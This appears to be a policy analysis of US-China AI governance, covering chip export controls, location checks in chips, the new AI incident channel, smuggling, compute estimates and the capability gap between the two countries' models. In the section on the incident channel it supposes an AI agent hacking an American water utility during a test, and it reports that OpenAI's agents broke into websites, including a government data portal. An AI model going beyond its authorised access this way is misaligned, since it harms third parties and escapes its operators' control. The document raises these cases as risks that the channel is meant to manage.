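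The United States imposed its AI chip controls alone, outside Wassenaar, in October 2022 and then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines. In November 2026 it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on a framework to protect AI goods, software and know-how that would give an adversary a real military or intelligence advantage, according to etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry replied that countries should not form closed "small circles" in AI.

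Even close American partners do not accept that Washington should decide their export controls. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters during a visit to Beijing that export controls were a Dutch decision and that Congress should not pass a bill tightening limits on chipmaking machines for China. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced of these machines, so no coordinated policy can work without Dutch cooperation.

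China has tried to establish a norm against undue restrictions on technology exports. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution on peaceful uses of technology. It expresses concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urges states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their obligations. The vote was 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most of its allies voted against.

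China won the vote, but the 78 countries in favor are well under half of the UN's 193 members. The resolution does not mention AI chips, and each government can decide which restrictions it considers undue. The vote shows that many developing countries resent export controls, but not that they think them illegitimate. China's own later export controls have also made its position harder to defend.

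### The claim against China

The argument that China challenges international norms on monitoring needs four premises:

- Other states broadly accept a particular expectation.
- China has accepted it too, or so many states have that China cannot fairly ignore it.
- Chinese practice departs from it.
- Beijing wants to weaken or replace the expectation, and is not merely slow to meet it.

The table applies these to both countries.

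| Expectation | Broad acceptance? | China's practice | US practice | Open opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing of frontier models | Yes, in words | Compulsory checks, but mostly of content; no joint tests with the network's members | Federal review is voluntary; joint tests with allies | Neither country |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Yes, for reports to a developer's own government | Reports go to Chinese authorities; limits on sharing software flaws abroad | Some states require reports; no general federal duty | Neither country |
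| Tracking of chips and large training runs | No | No public register of runs | Tracks exported chips; dropped federal reports on runs | China objects to American tracking of chips |
| Coordinated export control | Only among some exporters | Outside Wassenaar; controls its own exports alone | Works with allies but often acts alone | China |

The claim that China challenges international norms fails on at least one premise for each of the four expectations. China has endorsed testing and incident reporting and does not fully practise them, but it hasn't tried to persuade other countries to abandon them. It openly opposes American export controls, but the first premise fails in that case because too many states share China's objections or have stayed out of the argument for the controls to count as an international norm.

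The United States' record is not much better, since it has also endorsed testing without making it compulsory. It is stronger on joint testing, where it has shared methods and results with other governments. China checks products more strictly at home, but its filing system mostly screens for banned content, so a foreign government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from it.

A critic could answer that endorsement commits China to little, and that the real danger lies in what China means by safety. If Beijing persuaded other governments that a safety test should check whether a chatbot criticises the ruling party, it could change the norm while still using the word "safety". This is a better argument than the claim that China rejects monitoring, and whether it holds depends on what China does in international organisations.

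### China's action plan and its new organisation

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in that city. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as building data centres, sharing open-source models and helping poorer countries. The plan also calls for a system of risk testing, management of AI according to its level of risk, and the sharing of information about threats and emergencies, but it has no provision for giving foreign testers access to Chinese laboratories.

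The organisation seems to have been set up by September 2026. On 28 September a foreign reporter, quoted in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), described it to the Chinese foreign ministry as recently founded and asked whether China was changing its approach. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. It is not obvious why China also needs its own organisation if it wants the UN in charge. China could answer that the UN sets principles while the new body provides training and equipment, and many developing countries would welcome both.

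The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published three days before China's, includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies and accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The accusation has some basis, since the Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were drafting such standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other countries that technology partnerships with authoritarian governments would let those governments into their information systems.

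Technical standards can matter more than declarations, because poorer countries often adopt them instead of writing their own. But every large exporter tries to shape them. The American plan also includes selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, which would spread American standards in much the same way. China's effort would be different if it included a standard that required political censorship or secret access for the police, but its published proposals for the new organisation do not contain one.

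MOFCOM's promise to help exports between members of the new organisation is stronger evidence of a bid for influence, because countries that join might get Chinese AI technology more easily than those that don't. The promise is also somewhat at odds with Beijing's complaints about "small circles". A Chinese official could reply that any country may apply to join, whereas the United States chooses its partners. How much that difference matters depends on whether China rejects any applicants, which is not yet clear.

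Xi Jinping made similar offers at the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi, where he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These projects would make members more dependent on Chinese technology but would not by themselves change how anyone monitors AI.

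### Location checks in chips

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require that exported advanced chips be able to confirm their location. As introduced, the bill would also make exporters tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with, and would have officials study further security features.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described a method in 2024 that uses the time a chip takes to reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than a known speed, so the server can work out

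greatest possible distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most

3 × 200 ÷ 2 = 300 km away.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore. A smuggler who moved the chip to Shenzhen could not fake a quick answer without extracting its key. But a quick answer would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia. An overloaded network also causes delays, so BIS would have to investigate slow answers before treating them as evidence of smuggling.

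The check also does not identify who is using the chip. A data centre in Singapore could pass every test while renting all its computing power to a company in Beijing, so BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. It cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a blog post a few days later, its security chief opposed building in any "kill switch", because hackers could find and use it too. The CAC has not published evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

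The two governments were partly discussing different features. A chip that signs a number reveals its rough location but gives nobody control of it, whereas a remote switch could shut down a hospital's computers. Still, a Chinese buyer cannot easily inspect the low-level software in an American chip, and Congress could require another feature later. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers, which is unlikely to have reassured officials in Beijing.

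American officials reason the same way about Chinese products. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a ban on Chinese software and certain parts in connected cars, partly because Beijing might use them to collect data or control vehicles. The department did not need to prove that any car had a back door. If that precaution is reasonable for cars, the CAC was entitled to ask questions about chips.

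Consent determines whether location checks count as verification, as their American supporters claim. In arms control, the inspected country normally agrees to the inspection and often gets to inspect the other side. Under the American proposals, BIS would learn where exported chips were, but China would learn nothing about America's own chips. Location checks are more like end-use checks, in which a seller's government confirms that a buyer is using goods as promised. China already allows some end-use checks. In December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from a warning list after completing such checks with MOFCOM's cooperation.

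Beijing's objection is also stronger for some chips than for others. A Chinese company that lawfully buys an H20 has a fair interest in knowing everything the chip can send abroad. Someone who smuggles a more advanced chip through Malaysia has a much weaker claim to privacy, and location checks would mostly catch smuggled chips like these. China does not regard their arrival as a problem and has not proposed another way to find them.

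Optional software that Nvidia announced in December 2025 could be a compromise. It lets data-centre operators monitor their own chips, including their location, and an operator could share the results with BIS to get a licence. Chinese buyers could still refuse to install the software, and a smuggler certainly would.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a cordial meeting that produced no joint statement or project. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to chip controls. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the other, with the technical agencies in support. China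 seems to have seen the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Washington was slower to confirm it, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that it had issued no similar statement. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but also that "we want to have some".

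The talks began in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as MOFCOM confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the AI talks. MOFCOM called them the first AI dialogue, which is right only if the 2024 meeting doesn't count. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*.

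Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would answer the calls, and whether the channel would cover a stolen model or a market crash.

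Suppose that an AI agent built by a Chinese company breaks into the computers of an American water utility during a test. American engineers see an attack coming from China and cannot tell whether the Chinese army ordered it. A quick call between the two governments could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials knew about the test, but the company might not have noticed what its agent was doing, and might hide it if it had. Because Beijing could give the same denial after a real attack, the call would work much better if both sides had agreed in advance to share logs or other evidence.

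An accidental intrusion by an AI agent is plausible, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers a hotline between China and the United States a step in the right direction because neither government now has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was an accident.

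A channel between two governments also works only if both are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The balloon episode supports their argument, since military lines already existed and China chose not to answer.

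Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a direct alert channel. Exchanging testing methods would be the closest the two countries had come to shared monitoring, and it would be fairly safe as long as they withheld the most sensitive details.

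Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent announced a more specific agreement the next day, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

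VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It would go further than the nuclear commitment of 2024, but nobody has defined a major operation or explained how much a human must do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds could count as involved. In February 2026, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 others endorsed at a summit in Spain.

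It is less clear whether the officials' dialogue took place in November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th, but by early December there appeared to be no public confirmation that the officials had met. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the promised exchange, and The Korea Times had taken the November deadline to refer to that meeting. If so, the two governments technically kept their promise, but the leaders talked for an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so they had little time to compare testing methods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

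### Is the United States the larger departure?

Some Chinese scholars see the bilateral talks as evidence against the claim that China wants to rewrite the rules. In a commentary from its AI governance centre, Fudan University (2026) credits the May summit with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Huang Jing of Shanghai International Studies University makes a similar point about China's joint statement with the Netherlands, which supports multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN. Huang considers such talks urgent because armed forces already use AI. These are sensible arguments for holding talks, but they don't address the complaint that China shares little about its own models.

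The case against the United States rests mostly on its treatment of international bodies. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, which China and about 60 other countries supported. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate accused the UN of overreach. At the Shenzhen summit in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

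Those votes depart from American policy in 2023 and 2024, when Washington helped write the texts that are now the best evidence of a norm. The United States has opposed the institutions more openly than China has. But the UN panel reviews published science, excluding military uses, and cannot inspect laboratories or demand tests. A government could vote against it and still test its companies' models thoroughly.

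American policy is also less consistent than the speeches suggest. On the day of the Shenzhen speech, Fox News reported that President Trump had said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The administration seems willing to accept limits that it negotiates directly with Beijing, but not limits from a body where 193 countries vote. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks President Trump's confidence in the American lead makes these talks easier, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely.

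This arrangement has a drawback for smaller countries. If a Chinese or American model damaged a port in Kenya, Kenyan officials would have nobody to call through the new channel. China at least offers smaller countries a seat in its organisation and supports their vote at the UN. Partners of the United States get the results of tests on actual models, which may be more useful in an emergency, but only if they belong to the group that receives them.

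## What chip controls have done to China's AI capability

Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than American ones, partly because of US chip controls, yet their best models have usually been within a year of the best American models. Supporters of the controls emphasise the chip shortage, while critics emphasise how well Chinese models perform despite it.

The case for the controls rests on four claims:

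- The controls reduce the computing power that Chinese developers can use.
- Developers with less computing power build less capable models.
- Chinese chips and more efficient methods do not make up the difference.
- The resulting American lead is worth what it costs.

All four have to be true for the policy to work as intended. For example, a chip shortage would achieve little if Chinese developers could match American models without more chips.

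### Computing power in each country

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 counts as two, and a weaker chip counts as a fraction.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. According to a newer analysis of customs records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

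Epoch's estimates imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 72% share applied then, the United States had about 16 million. China had about two million, including smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total higher, at about 2.8 million. Two analysts separately reached nearly the same number, one by counting supply and the other by estimating demand, though the second admits to much guesswork. On either figure, the United States has more than five times as much computing power as China.

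The controls cannot explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In April 2026, Chan put that year's planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than these four.

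Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls matter. Smuggled chips in China can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could get enough chips legally. But Beijing now causes part of the shortage by discouraging purchases of chips that Washington allows.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

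Epoch made the estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The result depends heavily on the detection rate. The true total is twice what investigators report if they find half of all diverted chips, and ten times as much if they find a tenth. Epoch's central guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that they find about a quarter.

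The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then allowed for buyers who smuggle chips themselves. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

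Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs offices often classify goods differently, so a mismatch does not prove smuggling, but this one is very large.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the second-largest case of alleged diversion. According to reporting used by Epoch, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The missing 50,000 chips would provide about 111,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, or roughly 5% of China's total. Some may have gone elsewhere or been in storage.

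The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken over the investigation, but had announced no charges against Megaspeed when the two departments described the case in November 2026.

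Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reported that the case became a scandal that month because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The affair does not show where the chips went, and Huang's Senate testimony on 3 December is more useful evidence. According to PBS News, he told senators that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

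In the larger case, prosecutors allege that several people used a front company to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. They have charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of the servers to China, although they believe most went there.

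### Computing power that China rents

Rented computing is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure matches Epoch's estimate for smuggling, while the high figure is more than three times all the computing power inside China. If the high figure is right, the controls have changed where Chinese companies train models much more than how much computing power they can use.

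Cloud companies probably know the answer for their own customers but do not publish it. The November 2026 remote-access rule should give BIS better information about data centres abroad, though not about Chinese customers of data centres in the United States.

The controls have clearly reduced the number of advanced chips in China, but it is less certain how much they have reduced Chinese developers' use of such chips, because developers can rent them abroad. Rental also makes Chinese successes harder to interpret. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its very capable Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Moonshot did not respond. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 is evidence of weak enforcement, not of what a developer can do without American chips.

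### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual way to measure the gap between Chinese and American models is to take a Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. American companies built every model that led the index in that period.

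Government testers at CAISI reached a similar result. They tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind. Two of the benchmarks used non-public questions, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers.

Kimi K3 made the AI gap between China and the United States look much smaller. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that only two American models beat it in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline, but the article adds that Kimi K3 may depend on American technology.

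Other evaluations rated Kimi K3 lower. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model much worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

The type of test makes a big difference. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first for building web pages, with a score of 1,679 against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. These scores come from people choosing between two models' work. On the usual scale for such rankings, a lead of 48 points means that people would prefer Kimi K3's page about

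1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 57%

of the time. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, however, Kimi K3 answered only about 39% correctly and was far behind the best American models. A web page can please a user without requiring the long, exact reasoning that such problems demand.

| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | Best models from each country | 7 months on average |
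| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | About 8 months |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading closed models | 4 months or more; best guess 6 |
| Code Arena web-page test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 ahead by 48 points |
| Epoch's hacking index, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, from China's Z.AI, and leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking figure comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The same series shows that the gap is smallest just after a major Chinese release and grows until the next one. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a newer version of Claude Fable had overtaken the American models that Kimi K3 trailed in July. A journalist writing in July and an official speaking in September can therefore disagree about the gap and both be right about the models available at the time.

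Small differences in scores can also mislead. *US vs China*, a website that collects such comparisons, cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, compared with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points in 2023. The new figure comes from a ranking based on users' preferences, while the older ones appear to come from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The change of test could account for much of the apparent improvement.

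President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "very substantially" in AI, according to IANS's *US 'very substantially' leading China in AI*. If he meant a lead of a year or more, that fits the largest gap in Epoch's data but is well above the average. His claim is easier to defend if it refers to chips and data centres. Other estimates collected in PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?* ranged from David Sacks's three to six months, given in June 2025, to 18 months, the top of a range given by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Huang put the gap at "nanoseconds", but Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling more chips to China.

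The most reasonable estimate is that China's released models trail American ones by about half a year. The gap may be larger for the best systems inside each company, since public tests leave those out. A month also brings more progress now than it did in 2023, as Mowshowitz points out, so the difference in what the models can do can grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

### Does less computing power mean weaker models?

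The largest known American training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The largest Chinese runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the American one was

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (2 × 10^25) = 25 times larger.

Training runs for leading models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 25-fold difference is two years of growth. Chinese models are about seven months behind, but they would be two years behind if the size of the largest run determined capability.

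At fivefold growth a year, seven months of growth is only a factor of 5^(7/12), or about 2.6. Dividing 25 by 2.6 gives roughly 10, so Chinese developers seem to have matched American models of seven months earlier with about a tenth of the computing. This calculation probably overstates their efficiency, because Grok 4 was not the most capable American model for long and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than its rivals did. Many companies no longer publish enough information to estimate the size of a training run.

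Even so, ten times as much computing power makes a model less than ten times better, and a developer can train a good model on far fewer chips once others have shown what works.

Comparing final training runs also misses most of what developers do with their chips. Developers run many experiments to test methods, and Epoch AI found that final runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024. The share was also small at two Chinese companies, Z.AI (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%), and OpenAI spent about 14 times as much in total as the two combined. A chip shortage could therefore slow research at a Chinese company even when it has enough chips to train its next model.

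This effect may now be growing because AI models do more of the research. A company with more chips can run more AI agents to write code and test ideas, which should help it build its next model sooner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Computing power could come to matter more than it did when DeepSeek first surprised American companies in early 2025.

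### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its most powerful one, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 chips and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4% as many.

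The main problem is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data can move quickly to the processor, and Chinese companies make little of it. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and about a third depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis similarly expected SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity for Huawei's processors by the end of 2025, which would leave memory as the constraint.

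Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as it got domestically, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These percentages understate Huawei's importance to China, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide while most of Huawei's probably stay in China. Adding 880,000 H100-equivalents to China's estimated two million would increase the country's computing power by more than 40% in a year. Other companies also contribute, and Chan cites a plan by Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

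Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of those. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that domestic suppliers will hold about half the market in 2026. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia's share of the AI chips in Chinese data centres fell by 34% in the first half of the year.

Market share is a poor guide to whether domestic chips are adequate substitutes. If a government keeps out most foreign chips, domestic companies can take most of the market while their customers get less computing power than before. The figures show that Chinese companies are switching suppliers, but not that they are getting as many chips as they want.

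Epoch AI concluded from 1,604 Chinese job advertisements that laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. The delivery company Meituan may be an exception, as it claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) discusses this claim.

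Huawei has at least one site that could, in principle, train a very large model. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If the chips did useful work at the same rate as in the earlier H100 example, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the site would provide

81,000 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 36 days. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the run might take two or three times as long, which would still be practical. Yet no Chinese company had released a model trained with that much compute by October. Total computing power is evidently not the only obstacle. The chips also have to work together reliably for weeks, and a company that rents out its data centre to many customers may not want to give all of it to one training run.

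Horinger is small by American standards, with about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Can efficient methods make up the difference?

Chinese laboratories have worked hard to get more out of each chip. Besides mixture-of-experts designs, Chan describes sparse attention and quantization. With sparse attention, a model uses only part of the earlier text when it produces each word. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory they need by three quarters but can make the model less accurate.

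Tom's Hardware reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of training as the previous Kimi model's. If its rival made no comparable progress, a developer with a tenth of the rival's computing power would need two or three gains of that size to catch up, since 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 is about 16.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps developers with few chips more than those with many. That condition is hard to meet because American companies can read Chinese papers and apply the same methods on far more chips. They can also run more experiments to find new methods.

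Copying helps the follower in some ways. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through problems step by step, several other laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing. A follower doesn't have to repeat many of the leader's failed experiments. Training on the answers of American models can also reduce the computing needed several-fold. The author tentatively concludes that these advantages narrow a tenfold gap but don't close it.

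The seven-month lag fits this conclusion. Efficient methods have kept Chinese models much closer to U.S. models than one would expect from their computing power alone, but since 2023 no Chinese model has ranked first on the Epoch index.

### What the controls cost American companies

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best-known estimate of the cost. It compares American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS added to its restricted lists with similar companies that did not supply them, before and after each listing.

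In the weeks after a listing, suppliers' shares returned on average about 2.5 percentage points less than the general market's movement would predict. This shortfall, called an "abnormal return", equaled a loss in market value of $857 million per supplier, or $130 billion across all suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues also found lower profits, employment and bank lending.

The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they expected new restrictions. They did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* warns that foreign buyers may also avoid American suppliers for fear of future controls. In a later study, Crosignani and colleagues found that American mutual funds with more money in the affected suppliers had weaker and more volatile returns.

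The design separates the effect of a listing from general economic trends well, but it does not measure the cost of the AI chip controls specifically. It covers restrictions on named companies across many technologies, whereas the 2022 chip rules applied to a whole country. The $130 billion is a loss of market value, based on investors' expectations, not a loss of annual sales. The shareholders of a small supplier with one big Chinese customer may never recover their losses, but Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion while the controls were in force.

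*Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, models what would happen if American chip companies lost all or part of the Chinese market. A complete loss would cost them $77 billion in sales at first and reduce their research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and China would take over much of the business, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*.

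Losing sales to China could plausibly reduce chip companies' research, because they pay for it largely out of revenue. But a complete loss of Chinese sales would include many chips that the United States still allows companies to sell, so it greatly overstates the cost of the present controls. The loss is also smaller when other customers want the same chips. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to American data centres, a lost Chinese order mostly changes who receives the chip.

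The benefits are harder to put in dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case where the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year, each counted as roughly one H100. These chips would more than double China's computing power, and China could not produce that much itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Blocking these exports would preserve a large American advantage in computing power, but its value depends on how the United States uses it.

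A seven-month lead could be very valuable if AI soon speeds up its own development, or if the government uses the time to fix weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before other countries have equally capable hacking tools. It would matter much less if the main benefits of AI come from years of using ordinary models in factories and offices. The American industry as a whole seems able to afford the controls, but no study has shown that the lead is worth more than they cost.

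### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

Chan argues that the controls slow China's AI development now but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips while they could buy them. American restrictions on Huawei, followed by the 2022 and 2023 chip rules, gave these companies a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve. DIGITIMES reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek was working closely with Huawei on the design of its future chips.

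The shift to Huawei's chips could outlast the controls, because once engineers have rewritten their software for those chips, switching back to Nvidia takes time and money. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the Chinese market might be closed to Nvidia even if Washington relaxed its rules.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, replies that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. It adds that Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has, because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips.

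Beijing's resistance to H20 and H200 purchases supports the claim about demand, since a government that wanted only to maximize computing power would have welcomed both chips. But the resistance does not show what Beijing would have done without the controls, which may have made it more determined to avoid American chips.

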